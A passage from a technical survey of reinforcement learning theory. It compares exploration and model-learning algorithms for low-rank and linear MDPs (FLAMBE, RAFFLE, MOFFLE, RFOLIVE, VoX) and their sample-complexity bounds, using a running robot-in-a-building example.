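
The factor with v measures the error on the data. The likelihood bound and the scaling of μ imply that vᵀΛv is at most ξ = λd + 2 log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/n. The other factor measures how unfamiliar the feature vector φ is. Wherever φᵀΛ⁻¹φ is at most 1, the average error at the next step is at most A√ξ, whichever policy brought the robot there.

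### Explore or terminate

A state-action pair is known if φᵀΛ⁻¹φ ≤ 1. The proof uses an imaginary copy of the building in which the episode ends as soon as the robot leaves the known pairs. Agarwal and colleagues add up the errors over the episode, much as in the previous section, and show that P̂ predicts the probability of any event in this copy to within HA√ξ plus the probability that the robot leaves the known pairs. The probability of an event in the real building differs from that in the copy by at most the probability of leaving. So P̂ is accurate for the real building once no policy is likely to leave the known pairs.

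If the exploratory policy leaves the known pairs with noticeable probability, its next batch of data contains feature vectors with a large φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, and Λ grows. The elliptical potential lemma limits how often this can happen, just as it limits the planner's number of rounds. So in some iteration before J, the exploratory policy must stay almost entirely within the known pairs. If the planner chose that policy well, no other policy can leave them often either, and the model is accurate.

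The learner cannot detect when this happens, because the definition of a known pair involves the true features. It can still run all J iterations and return the last model. Λ only grows, so known pairs remain known and the guarantee also holds for every later model.

### Why the learned features cannot replace the true ones

It remains to show that the planner chooses well. Ideally, the next exploratory policy would maximise φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, but the learner knows neither φ nor Λ. Putting φ̂ in their place fails because an accurate model can have inaccurate features. If two zones contain nearly the same mix of tiles, a model can assign a command to the wrong zone and still predict the next tile almost perfectly.

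*Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (Uehara, Zhang and Sun, 2021) compares this with the case of known features. If the learner knows φ, then P̂ and P share it and differ by ⟨φ(s,a), μ̂ − μ⟩, so an exploration bonus can bound the prediction error at each state-action pair. If the learner must also estimate φ, P̂ and P no longer share a representation, and only average errors can be bounded. The learned features also change between iterations, so the potential lemma cannot be used to measure progress in them. The paper's own algorithm has the same difficulty, and the proof likewise measures progress with the true features, which the algorithm cannot access.

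FLAMBE applies the low-rank argument a second time, inside the learned model P̂. In P̂, the probability of reaching any given set of states at step h is linear in the learned features φ̂ₕ₋₁. A mixture of policies that covers all the directions of φ̂ₕ₋₁ therefore reaches every such set as well as any policy could, up to a factor and a small additive error. If a random action is then taken, the same holds for every set of state-action pairs. This includes the set of pairs that are not yet known, so the planner can cover them without identifying them.

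So if some policy can leave the known pairs in the model, the exploratory policy leaves them fairly often in the model. The model is reliable until the robot first leaves the known pairs, so the exploratory policy must leave them in the real building too, possibly at an earlier step than the planner intended. Whenever it leaves them, the robot collects data it lacked.

### The number of episodes

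With probability at least 1 − δ, FLAMBE returns a model whose average total variation error is at most ε at every step and under every policy, after a number of episodes of order

H²²A⁹d⁷ log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / ε¹⁰,

up to further logarithmic factors. The large exponents come from the chain of arguments above. The error on the data enters the final guarantee only through its fourth root, as √d · H²A · ξ^(1/4), because the proof takes one square root to get from squared errors to errors and another to balance the terms in the planner's guarantee. To bring this down to ε, ξ must be of order ε⁴/(H⁸A⁴d²), which requires n of order H⁸A⁴d² log(|Φ||Υ|/δ)/ε⁴. The potential argument allows for J of order H¹³A⁵d⁵/ε⁶ iterations. Multiplying n by J and by the H steps gives the bound.

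For H = 10, A = 10, d = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 10⁵⁰ episodes, ignoring the logarithm. Counting transitions in a tabular MDP takes about H|S|²A/ε² episodes for similar accuracy, which is fewer unless the building has more than about 10²³ states. If each state is a floor tile, the building has far fewer than that, but if each state is a black-and-white image of 10 × 10 pixels, there are about 10³⁰ possible states. The theorem matters because it was the first to show that a polynomial number of episodes is enough to learn an accurate model, however many states there are. Cheng and colleagues later reduced the 1/ε¹⁰ to 1/ε².

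Agarwal and colleagues also prove a much better bound for latent-variable models, in which φ(s,a) is a probability distribution over a finite number d′ of latent variables. (Such vectors are also called simplex features.) The number of episodes is then of order

H¹¹A⁵d′⁵ log(|Φ||Υ|/δ) / ε³.

In this version, the planner only has to find, for each latent variable, the policy most likely to reach it in the model. An equal mixture of these d′ policies reaches each latent variable at least 1/d′ times as often as any policy can. The number of iterations is also easier to bound, because every iteration that explores adds at least one pair of latent variable and step to those already known, and there are only Hd′ such pairs. With H = 10 and d′ = 20, the algorithm needs 201 iterations, whereas the general analysis allows for about 3 × 10³⁰. The total falls to about 3 × 10²⁵ episodes.

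To use this version, the learner must restrict Φ to features that are probability distributions, for instance by ending a neural network with a softmax layer. This version helps when d′ is close to d, which Agarwal and colleagues expect for many problems, including block MDPs. In the worst case, d′ is exponentially larger than d.

### The two subroutines

FLAMBE runs in polynomial time only if it has two subroutines, and Agarwal and colleagues do not prove that either can be implemented efficiently. One finds the pair in Φ × Υ with the highest likelihood. The other draws a next state s′ from a candidate model, given s and a. With 10³⁰ possible images, drawing one can still be hard even if the probability of each can be computed. Agarwal and colleagues argue that both subroutines can be approximated reasonably well when optimising over the classes is feasible, as with neural networks. For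 sampling, they suggest Langevin dynamics, which produces a sample through many small random steps.

The sampling subroutine lets the learner plan by simulation. P̂ is a linear MDP whose features φ̂ the learner knows, so it can run the linear-MDP algorithm of Jin, Wang and colleagues inside the model. Finding a policy within ε of the best takes about d³H⁶/ε⁴ simulated transitions, which use computing time but no episodes in the real environment.

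Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Computational Barrier*, are less optimistic about planning in a learned model. They measure computation in calls to a supervised learning routine. In the best reduction they know of, the planning FLAMBE relies on requires an error tolerance that shrinks like A^(−2H), which is a factor of 10⁻²⁰ for ten commands and ten steps. But this is an upper bound for one way of organising the computation and doesn't prove that planning is hard. The simulation method remains polynomial if sampling takes little computation.

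The learner can also plan in the real environment instead of sampling from the learned model, but this requires more episodes. Agarwal and colleagues assume here that some policy reaches each latent variable with at least a fixed probability η. This assumption implies that there are at most dA²/η² latent variables, so it excludes the most extreme low-rank MDPs.

There is some evidence that the greater richness of low-rank MDPs makes exploration computationally harder. Rohatgi and Foster study learners that can return to any state they have already seen. In a block MDP, such a learner can explore efficiently with a regression routine that only has to predict quantities determined by the latent state. They prove that the corresponding routine is not enough for low-rank MDPs, unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false. In their hard examples, the probability of the next state can depend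 on that state in arbitrary ways, and the learner has no candidates for μ. The result does not rule out FLAMBE, whose likelihood routine is stronger because it searches Φ and Υ jointly.

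## How cheaply can low-rank MDPs be explored?

In FLAMBE's analysis, with d = A = H = 10 and ε = 0.1, the robot repeats each exploratory policy about 10¹⁸ times per step before the learner revises its model. In RAFFLE, an algorithm by Cheng and colleagues, the robot runs each policy once per step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this reduces the total from about 10⁴⁸ episodes to about 10¹⁰.

### A bonus for whole trajectories

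In each iteration, and for every step h, the robot follows the current exploratory policy until step h − 1, takes random actions at steps h − 1 and h, and records the transition at step h. As in FLAMBE, the learner then selects the most likely pair of candidates from Φ and Υ, which gives it a model P̂ with features φ̂ and μ̂. It computes an exploration bonus for every state and action:

b(s,a) = min{ α √(φ̂ᵀ Û⁻¹ φ̂), 1 }.

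Here Û is the sum of φ̂φ̂ᵀ over the recorded data plus λ times the identity, and α is of order √(d² + A). The learner recomputes Û whenever the features change. The next exploratory policy maximizes the total bonus in the learned model, where the learner caps the total from each step onwards at 1.

A bonus made from learned features may be misleading about the error at a particular state and action. Cheng and colleagues show that its total nevertheless bounds the error along a trajectory. Let f(s) be the total variation error of P̂ in state s at step h, averaged over the action that some policy takes there. In a simulation that runs on P̂, next states follow the learned features exactly. Given the state and action at step h − 1, the average error at step h is therefore

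⟨φ̂(s,a), v⟩, where v = Σ μ̂(s′) f(s′).

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(φ̂ᵀÛ⁻¹φ̂) · √(vᵀÛv). The second factor depends on the model's errors on the recorded data, and the likelihood bound keeps it below α, up to constants. So the bonus at one step is large enough to cover the expected error at the next. FLAMBE's proof used the same inequality with the true features, which the learner doesn't know, but here the learner can compute everything in the bonus.

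This argument applies to the simulation, but the model oracle has to bound the average error in the real building. To connect the two, suppose the robot earned the error f as a reward at step h and nothing at other steps, which is a valid reward because f lies between 0 and 1. Let B be the largest total bonus that any policy earns in the simulation. The average of f in the simulation is then at most B, and Cheng and colleagues show that the real and simulated values of any reward totaling at most 1 also differ by at most B. (Both bounds need a small extra term for the first step, which has no earlier bonus to cover it.) The real average error is therefore at most about 2B under every policy. The learner stops when 2B plus the extra terms falls to ε, and returns its current model. FLAMBE has no such test and always runs for a fixed number of iterations.

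It remains to show that B eventually becomes small. The proof again measures progress with the true features. Both the bonus and the model error at step h have real averages that the true features at step h − 1 control, and the elliptical potential lemma limits how often these features can be unfamiliar. Over N iterations, the values of B add up to at most order

Hd √(A(d² + A)N).

If the learner hasn't stopped after N iterations, each value of B plus its extra term exceeds ε/2, and their sum exceeds εN/2. Both can hold only while N is at most of order H²d²A(d² + A)/ε². Each iteration uses H episodes, so RAFFLE achieves system identification with

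H³d²A(d² + A)/ε²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors.

The logarithmic factors are large. With a million candidates in each class and δ = 0.01, the proof's explicit constant and squared logarithm multiply the figure of 10¹⁰ by about 50 million, and another constant has no stated value.

The same number of episodes is also enough to find a policy within ε of the best for any reward that totals at most 1 per episode. RAFFLE's stopping rule bounds the error in value directly, which avoids an extra factor of H from errors that add up over the episode. If rewards can reach 1 at every step, totals can be up to H times larger, and the same absolute accuracy in value takes H² times as many episodes. The bound for system identification doesn't change, because it involves no reward.

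RAFFLE's learned features may be wrong even when its model is accurate, which matters if the owners want to reuse the features in a second building with the same φ. Cheng and colleagues add a procedure that simulates the values of many rewards in P̂ and fits features that predict all these values linearly. It needs no further episodes, but its guarantee assumes that the rewards are varied enough and that a single policy reaches every state with some minimum probability.

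### Why the number of actions matters

Cheng and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can find an ε-optimal policy in every low-rank MDP with fewer than about HdA/ε² episodes, which is 10⁵ at the values used above. RAFFLE's bound matches this lower bound's dependence on ε, and on A as long as A is below d², but it is still larger by a factor of about H²d(d² + A).

The proof uses a waiting room and a branching tree of corridors, much like the tabular lower bounds. The robot chooses when to leave, which corridor to take and which command to give at its end. It then lands in a good room or a bad room, usually with probability 1/2 each. One combination of arrival step, corridor end and command raises the probability of the good room to 1/2 + 2ε. The reward is 1 for finishing in the good room. A policy within ε of the best must use this special combination at least half the time, so the learner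 has to find it. There are about HdA combinations, each takes about 1/ε² trials to test, and an episode tests only one. Two commands are enough to steer through the tree, and the others matter only at the corridor ends, so A can be much larger than the number of states.

In this building, all pairs of corridor end and command have the same feature vector, except the special combination. A learner that knew φ could therefore spot that combination without testing the others. More generally, when φ is known, at most d actions with linearly independent features determine what all the others do. A short list of candidates for φ doesn't help much, because the learner still has to try the commands to find out which candidate is right. This is so even though the list needs only about HdA entries, one for each possible building, and the logarithm of its length is tiny.

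Known upper bounds for linear MDPs don't depend on the number of actions, A. Cheng and colleagues conclude that low-rank MDPs are strictly harder, comparing a lower bound of HdA/ε² for low-rank MDPs with an upper bound of d³H⁴/ε² for linear MDPs. This comparison proves their conclusion only when A exceeds d²H³, which is 100,000 when d = H = 10.

The theorem concerns finding a good policy for one reward, but the same buildings show that system identification requires at least as much exploration. Because the robot can steer to any combination with certainty, a model whose error is below ε under every policy must give the special combination a noticeably higher probability of leading to the good room. The special combination can therefore be identified from the model.

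### Learning features without modelling μ

RAFFLE and FLAMBE both need candidates for μ. If the states are camera images, each candidate has to describe how likely every possible image is, including the pattern on the carpet. A learner that only wants good policies can avoid this, because for any function f of the next state,

E[f(s′) | s,a] = ⟨φ(s,a), w⟩, where w = Σ μ(s′) f(s′).

The average of f(s′), given the current state and action, is linear in the true features φ, whatever μ is. The learner can therefore test a candidate for φ by checking how well a linear function of the candidate predicts f(s′).

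MOFFLE, which Modi, Chen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Model-free Representation Learning and Exploration in Low-rank MDPs*, makes this test adversarial. For each candidate φ̂, it searches a class of functions built from Φ for an f that φ̂ predicts badly. Even the true features can't predict f(s′) exactly, because the next state is random, so the score is the squared error of φ̂ minus the smallest squared error that any other candidate achieves on the same f. MOFFLE picks the candidate whose worst score is lowest, uses it to plan further exploration, and repeats. It ends up with features and a dataset from which it can later compute a near-optimal policy by regression, working backwards from the last step.

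The guarantee for MOFFLE assumes reachability, which means that some policy reaches each latent variable with probability at least η. Its number of episodes is of order d¹¹A¹⁴H⁷/min{ε²η, η⁵} if the learner can solve the contest exactly. At the usual values and η = 0.1, this is 10³⁷. A version with an easier optimisation problem needs even more episodes. When Φ is short enough to go through one candidate at a time, Modi and colleagues reduce the contest to computing eigenvectors, which is efficient, but the exponent of A rises to 50. (The much smaller bound that Cheng and colleagues quote for MOFFLE matches none of these.)

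### Exploring with a reward of zero

RFOLIVE, the algorithm in *On the Statistical Efficiency of Reward-Free Exploration in Non-Linear RL* (Chen, Modi and colleagues, 2022), doesn't need reachability. It starts from a class of candidate value functions, which in a low-rank MDP are the linear functions of the feature maps in Φ. A candidate's Bellman error is the value it gives to a state and action, minus the sum of the reward and the value it gives to the next state. The true value function has an average Bellman error of 0 everywhere.

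During exploration, the learner sets the reward to 0 everywhere and works with the differences between pairs of candidate functions. Every policy then has value 0, so a function that predicts a positive value at the start must be wrong at some step. The learner picks the remaining function that predicts the highest starting value, has the robot follow that function's policy, and finds a step where the function's average Bellman error is large. It collects and stores data at that step, then eliminates every function with a large error on this data. It stops when the highest starting value predicted by any remaining function is close to 0.

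Once the owners reveal a reward, the learner adds it to each of the original candidates, eliminates those that fail on any stored dataset, and follows the policy of the remaining candidate with the highest predicted value. If a candidate g greatly overestimates the reward its policy will collect, Chen and colleagues construct an exploration-phase candidate that has the same Bellman errors as g and predicts a large positive value when the reward is 0. The learner must have eliminated that candidate during exploration, and the dataset it used to do so now rules out g.

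With rewards of up to 1 per step, RFOLIVE needs about H⁸d³A log|Φ|/ε² episodes, plus a term for the complexity of the reward class. With RAFFLE's cap on the total reward, H⁸ becomes H⁶, and RFOLIVE needs 10¹² episodes at the usual values, about a hundred times as many as RAFFLE. RFOLIVE's requirement grows more slowly with d and is the smaller of the two when d exceeds about H³. But Chen and colleagues know of no computationally efficient way to carry out the elimination, so the result is mainly about how much data is necessary.

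They also prove that low-rank structure can't be weakened very far. Linear completeness is a more general condition, under which the average over next states of max f(s′,a′), with the max taken over a′, is linear in φ whenever f is. If the learner knows φ, RFOLIVE succeeds under this condition with polynomially many episodes. If it knows only a class Φ of candidate features, every algorithm needs a number of episodes that is exponential in H or polynomial in |Φ|, whereas in a low-rank MDP the number grows only with log|Φ|. This remains true even if the learner knows the reward and can restart from any state. In a low-rank MDP, the average of every function of the next state is linear in φ, so the learner can choose its tests freely. Linear completeness guarantees this only for functions built from the true features, which the learner doesn't know.

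### Choosing policies by volume

VoX, the algorithm of Mhammedi and colleagues, learns features through a contest like MOFFLE's. To explore, it looks for d policies whose average feature vectors form a barycentric spanner, meaning that every other policy's average feature vector is a linear combination of theirs with coefficients between −2 and 2. The probability that a policy reaches state s′ at the next step is the inner product of its average feature vector with μ(s′). So if none of the d policies reaches s′ with probability above p, no other policy reaches it with probability above 2dp. A set of policies with this property is called a policy cover.

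To find a spanner, the learner starts with d vectors and replaces one with another policy's vector whenever the swap would at least double the volume they span. Each search for a replacement is an ordinary planning problem with a reward that is linear in the learned features, and the learner solves it using the covers it built for earlier steps. About d log(d/ε) searches are enough.

Because the learned features are accurate only on average and the robot adds a random action, the final cover reaches each state, except those that are very hard to reach, with at least 1/(8Ad) of the highest achievable probability. Mhammedi and colleagues suggest that spanners tolerate this inaccuracy in the features because they depend only on average feature vectors, whereas elliptical bonuses also depend on average products of features. The first version of their algorithm required reachability, but the current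 one doesn't. At the usual values, VoX needs about 10²⁴ episodes.

### Which methods are model oracles?

The bounds in the table leave out logarithmic factors, except where log|Φ| is added to d. The bounds for MOFFLE and RFOLIVE allow a reward of 1 at every step.

| Algorithm | Assumption | Output | Episodes | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAMBE | Classes for φ and μ | Transition model | H²²A⁹d⁷/ε¹⁰ | Likelihood search, sampling from the model |
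| RAFFLE | Classes for φ and μ | Transition model | H³d²A(d² + A)/ε² | Likelihood search, planning in the model |
| MOFFLE | Class for φ, reachability η | Features and data for planning | d¹¹A¹⁴H⁷/min{ε²η, η⁵} | Contest over features |
| RFOLIVE | Class for φ, limited class of rewards | Data for planning | H⁸d³A/ε², plus a term for the rewards | No efficient method |
| VoX | Class for φ | Policy cover | H⁶A²d¹³(d + log∣Φ∣)/ε² | Contest over features, regression |

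Only FLAMBE and RAFFLE meet the definition of the model oracle. The other three methods let the learner find near-optimal policies but don't return transition probabilities. A learner with VoX's cover and a class of candidates for μ could still build a model by collecting data with the cover and choosing the most likely candidate, though RAFFLE would need less data. Mhammedi and colleagues note that without such a class, the data needed to estimate μ generally grows with the number of states.

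*Spectral Entry-wise Matrix Estimation for Low-Rank Reinforcement Learning* (Stojanovic, Jedra and Proutiere, 2023) uses no candidates at all. For each action, it counts transitions in a table of states by states, then replaces the table with the closest one of low rank, which averages out much of the noise in the counts. The analysis covers a favourable case where all transitions occur about equally often in the long run. There, the ℓ1 error is at most ε in every state after about |S|A/ε² transitions, compared with |S|²A/ε² for plain counting. With 10,000 floor tiles, that is 10,000 times fewer transitions. The remaining factor of |S| is unavoidable, since even the two-command example with the charging station and the broom cupboard requires data proportional to the number of tiles. The method also avoids the problem of exploration, because in this favourable case the robot visits every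 state often even if it repeats a single action forever.

### Is exploring harder than predicting?

None of these sample bounds limits how long the learner must compute. RAFFLE's guarantee assumes that planning in a learned low-rank model is efficient, so Huang and colleagues' doubts about FLAMBE's planning also apply to RAFFLE. A more basic question is whether a learner that predicts well can always explore.

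Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, study this question in block MDPs, where each camera image shows exactly one room. The prediction task is regression. The learner gets images with labels whose averages depend only on the room, and must predict the average label for a new image. Finding good policies in block MDPs requires being able to do this, and it is enough when episodes have one step or when the rooms follow one another deterministically. In general, however, the robot never sees which room it is in, so it isn't clear what labels the learner should predict. The images it learns from also depend on where it chose to go.

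For any constant C, Golowich and colleagues construct block MDPs in which reward-free exploration takes at least (HA|S| log|Φ|)ᶜ times as long as regression, where |S| is the number of rooms, so no fixed polynomial in these quantities bounds this factor. The proof assumes that a version of Learning Parities with Noise, a standard problem in cryptography, is hard. In this problem, each random string of bits is labelled by whether the number of ones in a secret set of positions is odd or even, and noise flips almost half the labels. The assumption is that the time needed to find the secret set grows faster than any polynomial as the noise approaches one half. The paper also shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that a regression subroutine isn't enough to find a good policy efficiently, even when the reward is known.

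Rohatgi and Foster show that, under a mild condition on Φ, regression on pairs of images is enough to explore block MDPs efficiently. The labels may now depend on the rooms in both images. For example, the learner could mix pairs of consecutive images with shuffled pairs, and predict which are consecutive. This reveals which rooms lead to which. They also prove the converse, that any efficient exploration method can be turned into a method for regression on pairs, so no weaker subroutine would be enough.

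Rohatgi and Foster trace their hardness result for low-rank MDPs to the ratio between the probabilities with which two policies reach the same state. In a block MDP, this ratio depends only on the underlying latent state, so a set of candidate maps from observations to latent states is enough to describe it. In a low-rank MDP, it depends on μ, the next-state factor of the transition probabilities. VoX does not need candidates for μ, but it has to solve a min-max problem over features, which is harder than regression.

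## Why is an accurate transition model harder to obtain in linear MDPs?

In general, a learner in a linear MDP can't build an accurate transition model without an amount of data that grows with the number of states, because it has no class Υ of candidates for μ. FLAMBE and RAFFLE start with such a class, though they have to learn the features φ, which the learner in a linear MDP already knows. If that learner also had Υ, it could run RAFFLE with a class Φ that contains only the true φ.

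### The size of an unrestricted class

Zhan and colleagues warn that treating a linear MDP as a low-rank one may make the number of episodes needed depend on |S|, unless the function class has a strong inductive bias, meaning that it rules out most possibilities in advance.

To see where |S| comes from, suppose there are M possible next states, so that μ is a table with d rows and M columns. If each entry can take ten values, there are 10^(dM) possible tables, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 2.3dM. Many of these tables don't give valid probabilities, but the logarithm of the number that do is still of order dM. With d = 20 and a million next states, 2.3dM is 46 million, whereas a class of only a million candidates has a logarithm of about 14. FLAMBE's bound is proportional to the logarithm of the number of candidates, so without restrictions on μ it grows in proportion to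 M.

This shows only that the known upper bound becomes large. A different method might need less data, so the question is whether any method can avoid the dependence on M.

### A million tiles

Even the simplest linear MDP shows the difficulty. Suppose the robot has a single command, which sends it from a fixed starting point to one of a million tiles. Let d = 1 and φ = 1 everywhere, so that μ is the list of a million landing probabilities. With only one command, there is nothing to explore or decide. Each episode gives one independent draw from μ, and the model oracle has to estimate μ with an ℓ1 error of at most ε′.

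Suppose the probabilities are nearly equal and the learner uses the observed frequencies as its estimate. After 64 million episodes, the robot has landed on each tile about 64 times. Each count has a standard deviation of about 8, and its average distance from the expected count is about 0.8 times that, or 6.4, which is a tenth of the count. Adding up these errors over all tiles gives an ℓ1 error of 0.1. The general formula after n episodes is

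ℓ1 error ≈ √(2(M − 1)/(πn)),

and solving it for an error of 0.1 gives n ≈ 6.4 × 10⁷.

A better estimator can't remove the dependence on M. Han, Jiao and Weissman (2014), in *Minimax Estimation of Discrete Distributions under ℓ1 Loss*, show that when M is fixed and n grows, no estimator can improve on the formula's worst-case error, even by a constant factor. They also prove a lower bound for finite n, which implies that with a million tiles, any estimator needs at least about three million episodes to guarantee an average error below 0.1. The necessary number of episodes is M/ε′², up to constants.

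The lower bound still applies when δ is small, even though the oracle's guarantee allows it to fail with probability δ. The ℓ1 distance between two distributions is at most 2, so failures add at most 2δ to the average error.

So no model oracle can work for all linear MDPs with a number of episodes that depends only on d, A, H, ε′ and δ, because some building has too many tiles for any such number. Jin, Wang and colleagues point out that no finite number is enough when there are infinitely many states. If the robot has d commands with separate features and unrelated landing probabilities, it has to gather the same amount of data for each command. This takes about dM/ε′² episodes, which matches the logarithm of order dM.

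This result describes the worst case, and a particular μ can be much easier to learn. If the robot always lands on one of seven tiles, a few hundred episodes will give a good estimate. But the learner can't rely on this without prior knowledge that μ is concentrated, and how much that knowledge helps depends on its form. Han and colleagues study distributions over infinitely many outcomes whose entropy, a measure of spread, is below a known limit. If the estimate must itself be a probability distribution, the worst-case error shrinks only like twice this limit divided by ln n. For an entropy limit of 2, about the entropy of seven equally likely tiles, an error of 0.1 requires ln n to be about 40, so n must be about 10¹⁷. The hard cases put most of the probability on one tile and spread the rest over an enormous number of others.

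This data would not help the robot's owners. Rewards in a linear MDP are linear in φ, and φ is 1 everywhere here, so any permitted reward function gives all tiles the same reward. The learner therefore knows the value of its only policy before the first episode.

### The worst function and the useful ones

Estimating a single average is far easier than estimating all of μ. Let f be a fixed function with values between 0 and 1, such as the brightness of a tile. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of f over n independent landings differs from the true average by more than ε with probability at most 2exp(−2nε²). For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 185 episodes are enough for any number of tiles.

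By then the robot has seen at most 185 of the million tiles. If the true probabilities are nearly equal and the learner uses the observed frequencies as a transition model, that model's ℓ1 error is above 1.999, almost the maximum of 2. Yet the same frequencies predict the average brightness to within 0.1.

Both can be true because total variation measures the error for the worst possible function. For any two distributions P̂ and P,

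½ ‖P̂ − P‖₁ = max |Σ (P̂(s′) − P(s′)) f(s′)|,

where the maximum is over all functions f with values between 0 and 1. It is reached by the function that is 1 on the tiles to which the model gives too much probability and 0 on the others. After 64 million episodes, these are the tiles that happened to come up more often than they should. Their true probabilities add up to about 0.5, but the model gives them about 0.55. Nobody could have named this function before seeing the data, because it consists of the model's own mistakes.

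An ℓ1 error of 0.1 therefore corresponds to an error of 0.05 for the worst function, so a fair comparison uses 0.05 throughout. With 95% confidence, one fixed function requires 738 episodes. A million functions fixed in advance require about 3,500, because the number of episodes grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions. Covering all functions requires tens of millions of episodes.

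Planning needs only a small family of functions. The learner works backwards from the last step, and at each step it needs the average value of the next state. In a linear MDP, the value of taking action a in state s and then acting optimally is

⟨φ(s,a), w⟩, where w = θ + Σ μ(s′) V(s′)

and V is the best achievable value from the next step on. But V has the same form, since V(s′) is the maximum of ⟨φ(s′,a′), w′⟩ over actions a′, for some other vector w′. So d numbers determine the whole value function, even if there are infinitely many states.

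The learner computes these numbers from its data, so V isn't fixed in advance, and the learner's estimates have to be accurate for every V in the family at once. This is feasible because the logarithm of the size of a fine grid over d numbers is of order d, up to logarithmic factors, rather than of order M. In the algorithm of Jin, Wang and colleagues, value functions also contain an exploration bonus, which adds a scale factor and a symmetric d × d matrix. For d = 20, this makes 231 numbers per step, compared with 20 million entries in μ for a million tiles. The algorithm never has to estimate μ accurately, so Jin, Wang and colleagues say that it can be seen as "model-free".

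Their proof also uses only part of the linear MDP assumption. It requires the average of V(s′) to be linear in φ(s,a) only for functions V in this family, while a linear MDP has this property for every function of the next state.

### What happens if rewards are arbitrary

The family stays small because rewards are linear in φ. A slightly larger example shows why this matters. Suppose the robot starts at a junction with two commands, "left" and "right", whose feature vectors are (1,0) and (0,1). Each command has its own unknown list of probabilities for landing on each of M tiles, and the robot then collects a reward that depends on the tile. The dimension d is 2, and μ consists of the two lists.

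Suppose first that the feature vector at the second step is (1,0) on carpeted tiles and (0,1) on bare ones. A linear reward then has one value on all carpeted tiles and another on all bare tiles, so the learner only has to find out which command is more likely to land the robot on carpet. However many tiles there are, fewer than 900 trials of each command are enough to choose within 0.1 of the best, with 95% confidence, for all such rewards at once.

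If the owners can reward any group of tiles, this becomes the single-state problem with two actions from the reward-free lower bound of Jin and colleagues. Acting well for all these rewards takes on the order of M/ε² episodes. The number of episodes therefore depends on M again, even if the learner only needs good policies and not a transition model. The transition probabilities still have rank 2, and the learner still knows the features of both commands.

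Such rewards are not linear in the two features of the tiles. Making them linear would require a separate coordinate for each tile. Then d would be at least M, and a bound polynomial in d would depend on the number of tiles.

### Assumptions that make the model learnable again

A learner that needs a transition model must have some prior information about μ. The most direct way to provide it is a class Υ of candidates, as in a low-rank MDP. In the example with a single command and a million tiles, suppose the learner has a million candidate distributions, one of which is correct. By the likelihood bound from FLAMBE's proof, about 13,500 episodes, instead of 64 million, are then enough for an ℓ1 error of 0.1 with 95% confidence. This guarantee requires the true distribution to be among the candidates.

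Another possibility is that the learner knows μ up to a linear map. Yang and Wang (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Feature Space*, assume that

P(s′ | s,a) = φ(s,a)ᵀ C ψ(s′),

where both φ and ψ are known and only the d × d′ matrix C is unknown. (Here d′ is the length of ψ.) In the building with 20 zones, φ could give the probabilities of reaching zones on an old map and ψ the probabilities of tiles within the new zones, while C says how old zones correspond to new ones. With 20 of each, C has 400 entries, whatever the number of tiles.

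The learner estimates C by ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients, predicting a rescaled version of ψ(s′) from the features φ of the current state and action. Yang and Wang's theorem bounds the regret, which is the total reward lost during learning compared with the best policy, but it does not bound the error of the transition model. Under their stronger conditions on the features, the regret over T steps is of order H²d√T, up to logarithmic factors.

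But a bound on that error follows from the same analysis. Let Λ be the identity plus the sum of φφᵀ over past data. With high probability, the estimate of C is close enough to the truth that, for every state and action,

‖P̂(· | s,a) − P(· | s,a)‖₁ ≤ c √(β φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where β is of order d, up to logarithms and constants that depend on the features, and c measures how large a combination of the vectors ψ(s′) can become when each has a coefficient between −1 and 1. The right-hand side is an exploration bonus. So a learner that explores until this bonus is small on average under every policy has an accurate model. Yang and Wang's own algorithm needn't reach that point, because it pursues a known reward and can neglect parts of the building that don't affect it.

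The constant c must not depend on the number of states. If ψ(s′) has a separate coordinate for every tile, then C is as unrestricted as μ was, d′ equals |S|, and c equals √|S|. The assumption is useful only if ψ(s′) has far fewer than |S| coordinates.

### Linear mixture MDPs

In a linear mixture MDP, the learner starts with d known functions pᵢ(s′ | s,a) and assumes that the true transition probabilities are a weighted sum of them:

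P(s′ | s,a) = Σ θᵢ pᵢ(s′ | s,a).

Only the d weights θᵢ are unknown. For example, the robot's owners might have three simulators, for dry floors, wet floors and crowded corridors, but not know how often each applies. Yang and Wang's model also has this form, with one weight for each of the dd′ entries of C. A general linear MDP does not, because its μ is not a combination of a few known functions.

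Zhang, Zhou and Gu (2021), in *Reward-Free Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, give a reward-free algorithm for this setting, UCRL-RFE. When the transition probabilities are the same at every step, it needs about H⁵d²/ε² episodes to prepare for any reward between 0 and 1 per step. A refined version needs H⁴d(H + d)/ε², and every algorithm needs at least order H²d/ε². The rewards need not be linear in any features. The junction example is consistent with this, because writing two arbitrary lists of landing probabilities as a mixture would take a number of known functions that grows with M.

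The theorem promises near-optimal policies and doesn't mention the accuracy of the estimated model. However, the proof contains what is needed for a model oracle. For a function f of the next state, let ψ_f(s,a) list the averages of f under the d known functions. The true average of f is then ⟨ψ_f(s,a), θ⟩. If θ̂ is the learner's estimate of the weights, its error is

|⟨ψ_f(s,a), θ̂ − θ⟩| ≤ β √(ψ_fᵀ Σ⁻¹ ψ_f),

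where Σ is now the covariance matrix of the regression data and β is of order H√d. Because the later reward is arbitrary, Zhang and colleagues can't restrict f to a small family. Their exploration bonus therefore uses the function f, among all those with values between 0 and H − h, for which the right-hand side is largest.

This is the same kind of maximum as in total variation, so the bonus also bounds the model's ℓ1 error at each state and action, up to a constant. Zhang and colleagues show that the total bonus is small on average under the policy that the learner returns, but their argument works for any policy. So if the starting state is known, the same number of episodes gives an estimated model whose average ℓ1 error is of order ε under every policy, at every step before the last. The estimate may include slightly negative probabilities, but replacing it with the nearest valid distribution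 at most doubles the error. Zhang and colleagues don't state this result, but it means that linear mixture MDPs do have a model oracle whose number of episodes doesn't depend on |S|.

The computation can still depend on |S|. Finding the worst function f is hard in general, so Zhang and colleagues suggest an approximation for finite state spaces that solves a linear program with one variable per state. For a million tiles, each program has a million variables. The approximation also raises the number of episodes from H⁵d²/ε² to H⁵d³/ε².

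## What can be guaranteed in linear MDPs without a transition model?

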